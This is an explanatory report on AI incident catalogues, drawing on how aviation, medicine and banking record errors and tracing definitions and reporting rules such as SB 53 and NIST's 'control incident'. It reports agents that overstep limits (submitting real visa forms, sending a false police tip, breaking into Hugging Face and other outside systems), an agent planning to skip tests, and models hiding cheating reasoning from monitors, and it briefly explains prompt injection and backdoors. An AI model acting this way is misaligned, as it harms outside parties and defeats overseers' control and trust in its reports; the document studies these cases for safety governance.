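# Incident catalogues for AI systems and what they take from safety engineering in aviation, medicine and finance

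## How aviation, medicine and finance learned to plan for error, and what AI catalogues exist

An incident catalogue is an organised record of failures and near misses, kept so that others can learn from them. Aviation, medicine and banking have kept such records for decades. Since 2018, researchers and public bodies have started similar catalogues for artificial intelligence (AI), borrowing much of their method from these industries. The newest catalogues cover AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a web browser or a bank account, and acting on other systems.

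The older catalogues are based on an approach called designing for error, which assumes that competent people make mistakes however well they train, and that parts wear out or break. The designer expects mistakes, looks for the conditions that made them likely, and changes those conditions. If nurses keep setting a drug pump to ten times the right dose, a hospital can discipline and retrain them, or it can ask why the keypad makes that mistake so easy. *A review of human factors and infusion pumps* calls the first response the person approach and the second the systems approach, which addresses latent failures, the weaknesses in a system that go unnoticed until somebody's error exposes them.

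### Cockpit levers and the first error collections

During the Second World War, American B-17 and B-25 bombers and P-47 fighters crashed on landing unusually often, although the aircraft worked and the pilots had excellent training. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, recounts that the military psychologist Alphonse Chapanis noticed that the controls for the landing gear and the flaps (wing surfaces that help an aircraft fly slowly) sat side by side and felt nearly identical. Pilots used them one after the other, and under stress they often raised the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Pilots of the C-47 transport, whose two controls sat apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake, which suggests that the cockpit design was responsible. Chapanis fixed a small rubber-tyred wheel to the gear lever and a wedge to the flap lever. Walsh reports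 that the confusion then almost disappeared, though she gives no crash counts from before and after. Manufacturers around the world adopted the shaped levers after the war.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, who worked at the same Air Force laboratory in Ohio, analysed 460 accounts of errors in operating aircraft controls. They wrote that engineers were customarily responsible for mechanical failures, while the people in charge of selection and training were responsible for pilots' errors. Fitts and Jones instead proposed that many accidents result directly from how equipment is designed and where it is placed in the cockpit. The accounts described pilots who operated the wrong control, forgot a control, moved one too far or could not reach it in time. Practically all pilots said they sometimes made such errors, whatever their experience or skill, which is hard to reconcile with blaming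 a few careless men. The remedies they listed were changes to equipment, such as standard layouts and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe.

An old newspaper report, *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, summarises an Air Force study of pilots' errors that is very probably this one, since the categories match. In half the errors, the pilot operated the wrong control. Nearly a fifth were adjustment errors, and nearly another fifth were due to forgetting. Confusing the flap and wheel controls alone accounted for one error in eight. The headline still attributed most crashes to pilot error, and the accident investigator in the story wanted both standard cockpits and more training.

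The Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), a companion study by Fitts and Jones of 270 errors in reading instruments, explains how they gathered their material. They asked pilots to describe in detail an error they had made or seen someone else make. They interviewed fifty pilots individually, using a wire recorder, and fifty more in groups, and collected 524 printed forms. They accepted only detailed first-hand accounts and kept every pilot anonymous. They then derived nine categories from the accounts. Thirty-six different pilots described misreading the three-pointer altimeter by exactly 1,000 feet, and most of them had believed they were higher than they were. The repetition of the same error suggests that the dial's design was at fault.

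Like every report-based catalogue since, the study could count only the errors that people noticed, remembered and reported. Of the 524 forms, 187 described an instrument error, a much lower share than described an error with the controls. Pilots may have made fewer mistakes in reading instruments, or, as Fitts and Jones also suggested, such mistakes may often go unnoticed or be harder to remember. The forms could not show which explanation was right. Neither collection measured accidents directly, so Physics Today's *Reading errors* (1948) was passing on an inference from errors to crashes when it said that a redesigned instrument panel might prevent a large proportion of aeroplane accidents. The inference was reasonable, and the case of the levers supports it.

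Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, named the general method, which had grown out of the wartime aviation psychology programme. An investigator collects accounts of specific events in which somebody's action clearly helped or hurt the outcome, and builds categories from the accounts instead of fixing them in advance. Researchers later used the technique to design job procedures and study nursing, among many other things. It has the weaknesses Fitts and Jones had already met. People remember recent and striking events best, some don't bother to give a full account, and the collected incidents don't represent the ordinary working day well. The technique is therefore good for identifying kinds of error but not for estimating how common they are.

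Error categories from one industry may not fit another. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) tested adapted versions of the 1947 questions on errors in flying, driving and using computers. The categories for control errors carried over well, and drivers and computer users made very similar errors. The categories for errors in reading instruments carried over less well. Anyone who borrows a classification for AI should expect the same unevenness and check how well each category fits.

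### What the three industries built

Aviation turned these collections into permanent institutions. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for flight crews and others, and separate boards investigate accidents. Many investigators sort causes with the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes its four levels: the unsafe act itself, the preconditions for it, unsafe supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Finding that a pilot pulled the wrong lever covers only the first level. To cover the other three, the investigator also has to ask about the cockpit, the roster and the airline's management, and the answers usually suggest more useful changes than telling pilots to be careful.

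Medicine began planning for error in earnest with "To Err Is Human", a 1999 report from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body. The report argued that most medical errors come from faulty systems and processes, and that hospitals should make it harder for staff to do the wrong thing and easier to do the right one. It also called for mandatory reporting of serious harm and voluntary reporting of lesser events. *Safety in Healthcare* names aviation as the example that medical writers cite most often, and adds that clinicians need to adapt its practices to their own work. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that the health sector's reliance on voluntary reports left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare.

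Banks came to plan for error through regulation. They had long measured the risk that a borrower defaults or that a market price moves. In 2004 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, added operational risk, which is the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Its rules, known as Basel II, required banks to hold capital against such losses and sorted them into seven types, from internal fraud to mistakes in processing transactions. This gave banks a reason to record errors such as mistyped orders and work out what they cost. Because banks can measure severity in money, their records are easier to add up than a hospital's. But a record of losses can leave out a mistake that happened to cost nothing, even if the same mistake could ruin the bank next time.

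### AI agents and the two kinds of AI catalogue

Ezell and colleagues mention an agent whose user had given it remote access to a computer. It made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An investigator can learn very little from the outcome alone and needs the trace, which is the recorded sequence of the agent's inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results in one run. The investigator can then ask the kind of questions Fitts and Jones asked about levers, such as whether the agent misread an error message, whether it had more access than the task needed, and whether a confirmation prompt would have stopped it.

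AI catalogues start from either outcomes or traces, which are records of agents' runs. Event registers collect publicly known harms involving any kind of AI system. Trace-based error taxonomies are sets of error categories that researchers build by reading traces.

The best-known register is the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020. Members of the public submit news reports, official statements and similar pages, which editors review and group into incidents. According to Dixon and Frase, it held 547 incidents and 2,813 reports in September 2023. By late September 2026, the highest numbers on its home page were 1697 for incidents and 7977 for reports. The true totals may be somewhat lower if editors have merged or removed entries, but the collection has roughly tripled in three years.

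AIAAIC, short for the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository, dates from 2019 and works in a similar way. Its editorial team looks for cases and processes media reports submitted by the public. By Dixon and Frase's count, it had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023, about double the AI Incident Database's figure for the same period, partly because AIAAIC also includes controversies. The two registers differ in which cases they include and what they record about each one, so they can't simply be added together.

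The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that draws on news media it considers reputable. Software finds the articles and groups them into events, so the total depends on the grouping method, and comparing it with an editor's count would be misleading. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) classifies cases from the AI Incident Database by cause and type of harm. Because the tracker and the database share the same cases, agreement between them is not independent confirmation. The Agent Incident Registry covers only incidents involving agents.

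The AI Incident Database is a general register, and its home page showed five incidents in late September 2026. In two of them, police officers used a network of licence-plate readers to follow women they were or had been involved with. In another, a man allegedly made sexual images of a former neighbour with AI tools. In the fourth, an attacker reportedly planned a stabbing with the help of the chatbot ChatGPT. In the fifth, an AI scribe, a program that writes up medical appointments, put a false claim of drug use into a patient's record. Five entries are too few to represent the whole database, but only the scribe is a clear case of an AI system getting something wrong, and none of the five involves an agent. One of the police cases rests on a news story from October 2022, so it took nearly four years to reach the database.

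Registers cover many companies at once and record what happened to the people affected, and a developer cannot keep a case out by staying silent if a journalist has the story. But a failure has to become public before a register can include it. AIAAIC's definition of an incident requires an event "that becomes public". The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, events that caused no harm but could easily have done so, yet few newspapers will run a story about an agent that almost deleted a customer's files. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, and that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

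Public sources also contain little information about causes. Ezell and colleagues point out that the registers usually lack an agent's reasoning text and browsing history, because that material is sensitive and no one has to disclose it. Editors sometimes have to guess, and one classification of technical failure causes in the AI Incident Database lets them mark each cause as "known" or "potential".

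Researchers who build a taxonomy from traces work much as Fitts and Jones did. They collect failed agent runs, read each one to find where it went wrong, and group the failures until the categories cover them. MAST, a taxonomy for multi-agent systems, was built this way. The method picks up failures that hurt nobody and would never make the news. Ezell and colleagues describe an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent planned, in its reasoning text, to cheat by skipping the tests on its code, which a reader of the final output alone could easily have missed.

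Traces also have limits. Researchers can only read the runs that somebody recorded and agreed to share, and those often come from tests, where the tasks are tidier than real work. The reasoning text is also less dependable than a pilot's anonymous account. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised models for reasoning about cheating, and the models learned to hide the behaviour. Much of the harm also happens after the trace ends. In the scribe's case, a full trace might show whether the program misheard a word or invented the claim while summarising, which is unclear from the news story. But the trace would end at the finished note and wouldn't show how the note affected the patient, who discovered that herself.

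Even companies that hold all their own operating data depend on people to report some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A catalogue of agent failures therefore needs both human reports and system traces, ideally of the same events, but public registers seldom have the traces.

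The work of building such a catalogue, or of judging someone else's, runs through these steps:

1. Decide what counts as an incident, and whether near misses belong.
2. Get people and companies to report.
3. Record what the agent did, and find the step that went wrong.
4. Classify the error so that different people reach the same answer.
5. Examine how each part can fail before it does.
6. Investigate serious incidents as failures of the whole system.
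7. Count incidents against the number of opportunities for failure.
8. Change the system, then check that the change worked.

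## Deciding what counts as an incident

Every catalogue needs a rule for what goes into it, and aviation, medicine and banking each chose a different one. Aviation's rule is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. By its definition, an accident is an event in which somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers damage that affects its strength or the way it flies, or the aircraft goes missing. The event must happen between the time the first person boards to fly and the time the last one gets off. A serious incident is one whose circumstances made an accident highly probable, such as when two airliners avoid a collision only by swerving. Any other event that affected the flight's safety, or could have, is an incident.

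Annex 13 defines precisely which events count as accidents. A broken arm makes an event an accident, but a simple fracture of a finger does not, and neither does an injury that one passenger inflicts on another. A country must investigate every accident on its territory and every serious incident involving an aircraft of more than 2,250 kilograms, while lesser incidents mostly go to reporting systems.

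Hospitals in many countries use an index of medication errors from the American National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. Its nine categories are lettered A to I. Category A covers circumstances that could cause an error, such as two drugs with near-identical labels on the same shelf. Category B covers errors that never reach the patient. C and D cover errors that reach the patient but do no harm, and the rest range from temporary harm to death. The index therefore includes hazards that Annex 13 would leave out until something happened in flight. It excludes harm without error, such as an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed drug.

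Banks decide what counts as an incident by how much money they lost. The Basel Committee's current rules require a bank to record an operational loss of 20,000 euros or more, and national supervisors may raise the threshold to 100,000 euros for larger banks. Two clerks applying that rule will nearly always agree. But if a trader types an order a thousand times too large and the exchange rejects it, the bank has lost nothing and need not record the mistake.

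### The AI definitions side by side

AI has no agreed rule for what counts as an incident. Sidhu and colleagues compared the definitions in use and found that most of those written for policy require harm to have happened, while some broader ones include events that could have caused it. In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* added a definition that doesn't depend on harm, using the term "control incident" for an event in which an agent breaks its limits. Three American agencies published the guidance: NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), which develops technical standards, the NSA (National Security Agency), an intelligence agency, and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), which helps protect civilian networks. The guidance follows the Trump administration in calling AI "super intelligence". It is voluntary and mainly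 for organisations that train or test highly capable agents.

| Definition | What it covers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment, involving an AI system | Included |
| OECD: incident | Injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; harm to property, communities or the environment | Excluded |
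| EU AI Act: serious incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Excluded |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: critical safety incident | Three kinds of event that require actual harm, and one kind of deception by a model that does not | Only the deception |
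| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | Significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise limits set by its operator | Defined separately |

The AI Incident Database has the loosest definition of an incident, partly because it includes the word "alleged", which lets editors add a case before anyone has proved it. The OECD doesn't count near misses as incidents but classes them as "AI hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The EU's list resembles the OECD's but has higher thresholds, so a power cut that engineers reverse within the hour would probably not qualify as a disruption of infrastructure. The EU had reason to be strict, because classifying an event as a serious incident triggers a legal duty to report it.

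SB 53 is a Californian law of 2025 on frontier models, the most capable AI models. A critical safety incident under SB 53 is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves the word "catastrophic" for a single event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage.
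- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit it.

New York's RAISE Act, as finally amended, uses the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied its definition to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage.

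A control incident occurs when an AI agent takes a significant action that nobody told it to take, and the action compromises an explicit or implicit limit that the operator set to define the task or to keep people in charge of the agent. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if no outsider is affected. NIST, NSA and CISA contrast a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with a cybersecurity incident, where a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's servers, but an agent that makes an unauthorised payment may cause a control incident without attacking any computer.

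The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. A near miss usually means an event that nearly caused harm. Suppose an agent escapes its test environment and accesses the internet but damages nothing. The AI Incident Database would treat this as a near miss at most, while the federal guidance counts it as a full incident. Under the guidance, it would be a near miss if the agent found a way out but was stopped before escaping. Anyone who merges records from the two sources has to distinguish the two meanings.

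The guidance is not binding, but its definitions are likely to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, according to an analysis in the National Law Review.

### Twenty visa applications

One case shows how much these definitions differ. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misbehaviour by the company's Claude models, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. According to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*, an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to open, or closed by accident, the model submitted the real form on the government website. It did this several times in the same evaluation.

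A State Department spokesman said that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that all 20 were incomplete, so the department did not process them. Nineteen arrived in August and one in May. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in its own account, never said which agency received the form. The two accounts probably describe the same events, but that is an inference.

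The OECD definition excludes the case because nobody was injured, no infrastructure failed, and an unprocessed form violates none of the rights on the list. At most it was a hazard. The EU AI Act excludes it for the same reasons, and may not apply to an American test on an American website anyway. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also exclude it, since there was no injury, no catastrophe and no sign that the model was deceiving Anthropic.

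Whether the case belongs in the AI Incident Database depends on whether an editor thinks 20 bogus applications amount to near harm. If the department had processed them, they could have wasted consular officers' time, or left a false record against a real person if the model had used that person's details. That is probably enough for a register that accepts near harm, but a stricter editor could reasonably argue that an incomplete form would not have hurt anyone.

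Only the federal definition clearly fits. The operator set the model a task on a practice form, and the model left the form for a live government service without being told to. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, considers the episode very close to the control incident that the guidance describes. It is unclear whether the episode was "significant". Anthropic says that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and the guidance has no severity scale. Under the guidance, each organisation sets its own criteria and common scores are left to future work, so two developers could grade the same 20 forms differently. The medication index would help because it has a category for errors that reach the patient but do no harm.

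The word "implicit" in the federal definition also affects what counts as an incident. In another of Anthropic's tests, a Claude model sent an invented tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Mint reports that the model's instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting destructive content, but did not explicitly forbid submitting forms. If only written rules counted, the false tip might not be an incident. Including implicit limits allows it to count, but someone then has to judge what the operator would obviously not have wanted.

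### Why the Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

The wording of SB 53 suggests why, although this is a reading of the law, not the officials' own reasoning. Stolen weights and loss of control count as incidents only if someone is killed or injured. There are no reports that the breach injured anyone, and it did not cause harm on the scale of a catastrophe. An agent can therefore escape its developer's control and break into another company without triggering the duty to report.

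That leaves deception, the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no actual harm. The agents attacked Hugging Face, but the law concerns deception of the developer, OpenAI. Officials would have needed evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and that this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The exception for tests probably made no difference, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception and this one was meant to measure hacking.

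Since the RAISE Act copies the definition, the answer would probably be the same in New York. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but a company can do that without conceding that an event meets the legal definition.

GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. The argument for this is strong, because a breach reveals a failure of containment even if nobody is hurt, and the next failure could be worse. The argument against it is that "could have caused harm" is a vague basis for a legal duty, and a cautious company might send the regulator too many trivial reports. Aviation rules define incidents broadly but attach the heaviest duties only to the worst of them. An AI law could do the same by requiring a report when an agent gains unauthorised access to a third party's systems and leaving smaller lapses to voluntary reporting.

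### Actions caused by prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something an agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as an instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the resulting action as "instructed" because an adversary directed it. They treat the actions of a backdoored model, which someone has secretly altered to misbehave on cue, the same way. Neither prompt injection nor a backdoor counts as the primary cause of a control incident.

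Hoefer defends distinguishing attacks, in which someone manipulates an agent, from problems with the agent's own behaviour, in which it crosses a boundary unprompted. The two need different remedies, since filtering hostile text does not stop a model from looking for the real form when the practice one breaks. Annex 13 makes a similar distinction, since it excludes injuries inflicted by other people and requires investigators who suspect sabotage to inform the security authorities.

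MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering a two-part update to its main guide on incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Prompt injection attacks would fit in the first part.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of prompt injection a blind spot for the affected organisations. He has a commercial interest in the subject, but he is right that a company whose files an agent has deleted suffers the same loss whoever gave the instruction. The company also can't tell who gave it unless somebody reads the agent's trace, which the developer usually holds. A catalogue that excludes prompt injection would have to settle the cause of an event before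 deciding whether to record it.

Another objection comes from designing for error. An agent that obeys a stranger's text on a web page has a weakness that its designers can reduce, for instance by limiting what it can do after reading untrusted material. Calling the action "instructed" draws attention to the attacker and away from the conditions that let the attack work, much as "pilot error" once drew attention away from the levers. A case can also be mixed, for example if an injected instruction tells an agent to open one file and the agent goes on to copy the whole folder.

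Excluding events that involve an attacker makes sense in guidance on containing agents that misbehave on their own, but a general catalogue would lose too much. It is better for a general catalogue to include both kinds of event and record whether an attacker was involved, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

### Events during training and testing

Developers test agents partly to make them fail, so it may seem odd to call a failure in a test an incident. If an agent attacks a dummy server because its testers asked it to, it has followed its instructions. The model being tested may also differ from the released version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the Claude models in the company's cybersecurity tests ran without the safeguards it puts on released models. A catalogue that included every bad test result would also make the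 developers who test most thoroughly look the most dangerous.

The volume of transcripts is a practical obstacle. After finding several breaches in its tests, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four breaches Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. It still relied on a model to judge the behaviour of models, and few smaller organisations could afford a search on that scale.

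The best argument for including tests in an incident catalogue is that models have broken into real organisations' systems during them. A catalogue limited to released products would omit these breaches, along with other unauthorised actions during training or testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of organisations that had no part in the test. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The company later found a fourth case. Between July and October 2026, according to TechRadar, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised action during training or testing, about half of which reached an outside party.

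Laws and definitions differ on whether incidents before release count. The OECD definition mentions both the development and use of AI systems, but requires harm. The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

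In aviation, a crash in a simulator is not an accident, but Annex 13 makes no exception for test flights, because a test flight can hit a real house. A workable equivalent for AI agents is to ask whether the agent stayed within the limits of the test. If it attacks its assigned dummy target, the attack belongs in the test results. If it tries to leave the test environment and a safeguard stops it, the catalogue should record a near miss. If it reaches a real company's server, the catalogue should record an incident.

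## Getting people and companies to report

A near miss leaves no wreckage and usually no victim, so it enters a catalogue only if somebody reports it. The people involved often have reason to keep quiet, because an honest report could lead to a lawsuit or the loss of a licence. Aviation adopted the best-known solution after a crash that a shared warning might have prevented.

### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

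On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach, and they took this as permission to descend straight away. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

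The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, opened a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA, which has no power to punish them, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 and takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

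The system is confidential but not anonymous. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, so NASA's analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, can phone to ask what a sentence means. NASA then stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy. It also removes names and other identifying details from the account. The exceptions are reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names attached.

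A prompt report also earns the pilot limited immunity. The FAA has undertaken not to use the reports to punish the people who file them, again except for accidents and crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, for instance from radar records, the pilot can produce the stamped strip. The FAA then waives the fine or suspension, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent;
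- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it.

The FAA can still enter the violation on the pilot's record. The arrangement does not stop an employer from disciplining the pilot or an injured person from suing.

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a report he filed. Another radio call had blocked part of a controller's message, and he thought he was cleared into busy airspace when the controller had told him to stay out. He flew through a corner of it without incident. He reported the mistake because NASA had nothing to gain from blaming him and because another pilot could mishear the same words in worse conditions. Without his report, the authorities might have known that an aircraft had entered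 the airspace but not why.

NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976, though these totals don't measure how often errors occur. When a report describes a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it. It also gives the public a searchable database of reports and a monthly bulletin called CALLBACK.

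### Hospitals and banks

Hospitals have reporting systems too, but staff use them much less than the designers hoped. In 2012 the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services published a study of patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Doctors read a sample of patients' medical records to find cases of harm, and investigators asked each hospital whether its reporting system had recorded them. The systems had recorded about 14% of the cases.

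According to hospital administrators, staff had not recognised about 61% of the events as something to report, and had missed another 25% that they would usually have reported. Fear of punishment was therefore probably not the main reason why events went unreported. A nurse who regards a pressure sore as an ordinary complication won't report it, however well the law protects her. Staff need a clear list of what to report, and the hospital needs a second way to find events, such as the review of records that revealed the missing reports.

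Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can send safety reports to approved bodies called patient safety organisations, and courts generally cannot make the hospitals hand over those reports. The law does not protect the patient's medical record, so an injured patient can still use the record to bring a case.

Banks share records of their operational losses through ORX (Operational Riskdata eXchange), a private association. Twelve banks founded it in 2002, and it now has around a hundred members. Each member submits its losses of 20,000 euros or more in a standard format. ORX removes the banks' names, pools the figures and returns the combined data to its members. A bank that has never suffered a large fraud by one of its traders can then see how much such frauds have cost others.

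Regulation gave banks a reason to join ORX. Under Basel II, a bank that wanted to use its own model to calculate its capital for operational risk had to include loss data from outside the bank, and ORX was a convenient source. Members also get data only if they contribute their own. The arrangement works well for banks, but outsiders cannot see most of the pooled data. An industry exchange for AI incidents could easily limit outside access in the same way.

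### Legal deadlines for AI incidents

The European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report certain AI incidents, but only some of these duties apply so far.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | In force in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 |
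| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | Yes, since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident | Yes, since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A state oversight office | 72 hours after determining that an incident has happened | No. It takes effect in January 2027 |

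A voluntary EU code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". Developers who sign it promise to send a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. SB 53 also sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

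California borrows part of NASA's approach. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year. But developers gain no immunity by reporting, and can be fined up to a million dollars for failing to report. The deadlines also apply only to events that meet the legal definition, and state officials say the Hugging Face breach did not meet it.

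On 9 October 2026, the Trump administration announced a broader requirement that AI companies notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). The Super Intelligence Force, a new government unit that oversees AI, made the announcement. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) adds that the Force called this a national security obligation but gave no penalties or means of enforcement. A week later, the Force again told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). A company that wants government contracts may well comply, but it is unclear what would happen to one that refused.

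### Voluntary disclosure

Most of what the public knows about incidents during training and testing comes from developers' own announcements. Anthropic publishes a system card, a document on safety and behaviour, with each new model, and a risk report every three to six months. It now also publishes separate reports on its models' behaviour, including that of 9 October 2026. In that report, Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so it gave less detail about each case. The public knows that two of them were the Philadelphia police and the State Department because officials there spoke up.

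Companies that test models for developers may also know about an incident, and their accounts can add facts. Irregular, a testing contractor, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its engineers invented a company name for a hacking exercise without noticing that it matched a real internet domain, which a handful of models then tried to get into. But evaluators may not be free to publish what they find. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought control over what their evaluators publish. Developers have some legitimate reasons for this, such as keeping an unrepaired weakness secret, but pilots can report to NASA without their airline's approval.

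### The SAFE proposal

In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 100 technology companies and other organisations, proposed an exchange modelled partly on NASA's. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) as a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents and near misses. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat helped to draft the proposal, and one of them had been the victim of an AI agent attack a few weeks earlier.

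Under the proposed timetable reported by Cybersecurity Dive, a member would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data and four business days to report an incident to the exchange. It would have 30 days to publish a preliminary report, "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". That exception could let a company's lawyers delay almost any report.

SAFE's reviews would cover the model, its safeguards and tools, its software environment, the monitoring, the operators and any outside suppliers. This breadth is a good feature of the proposal, because a review of the model alone might overlook a contractor's choice of company name. SAFE might also publish tests and detection rules, which other companies could use without knowing where the original failure happened.

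The proposal has no equivalent of the FAA's promise. SAFE would not change existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, and a private alliance cannot waive a fine or stop a lawsuit. A court might also order a company to hand over its report. American hospitals needed an act of Congress to protect their safety reports, and AI companies would probably need one too.

Confidentiality would also be harder to keep. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models. If a summary mentions a very large group of agents and an unreleased model, readers will guess the developer. SAFE could wait to combine several cases into one summary, but other companies would then get the warning later.

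Accascina accepts the comparison with NASA but objects to who would run SAFE. NASA is a public body with no commercial interest in the reports, whereas SAFE would be built around its members, with governments admitted only as observers. He worries that companies close to the leading AI markets would settle the categories and procedures during a pilot phase, before anyone else could influence them. He also wants lessons to be public by default, with narrow exceptions that the company involved would not decide alone. NASA's open database is a better precedent for this than ORX, which mostly serves its own members.

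SAFE does not appear to have gone beyond a draft. Cybersecurity Dive noted at the time that OpenAI and Anthropic did not belong to the alliance, so the exchange could have opened without the two companies behind many of the year's known incidents. None of the disclosures described below came through the exchange.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Outsiders discovered several of the year's incidents. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores writes that Hugging Face had detected and contained the July intrusion by the 16th, and that OpenAI disclosed its part on the 21st. Flores also describes an earlier case at Alibaba, where a firewall detected an agent called ROME breaking out during training. The team first suspected an ordinary attack and found the real cause only by matching the firewall's timestamps against the training records. The episode appeared as an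 anecdote in a much longer technical paper, and the press missed it for months.

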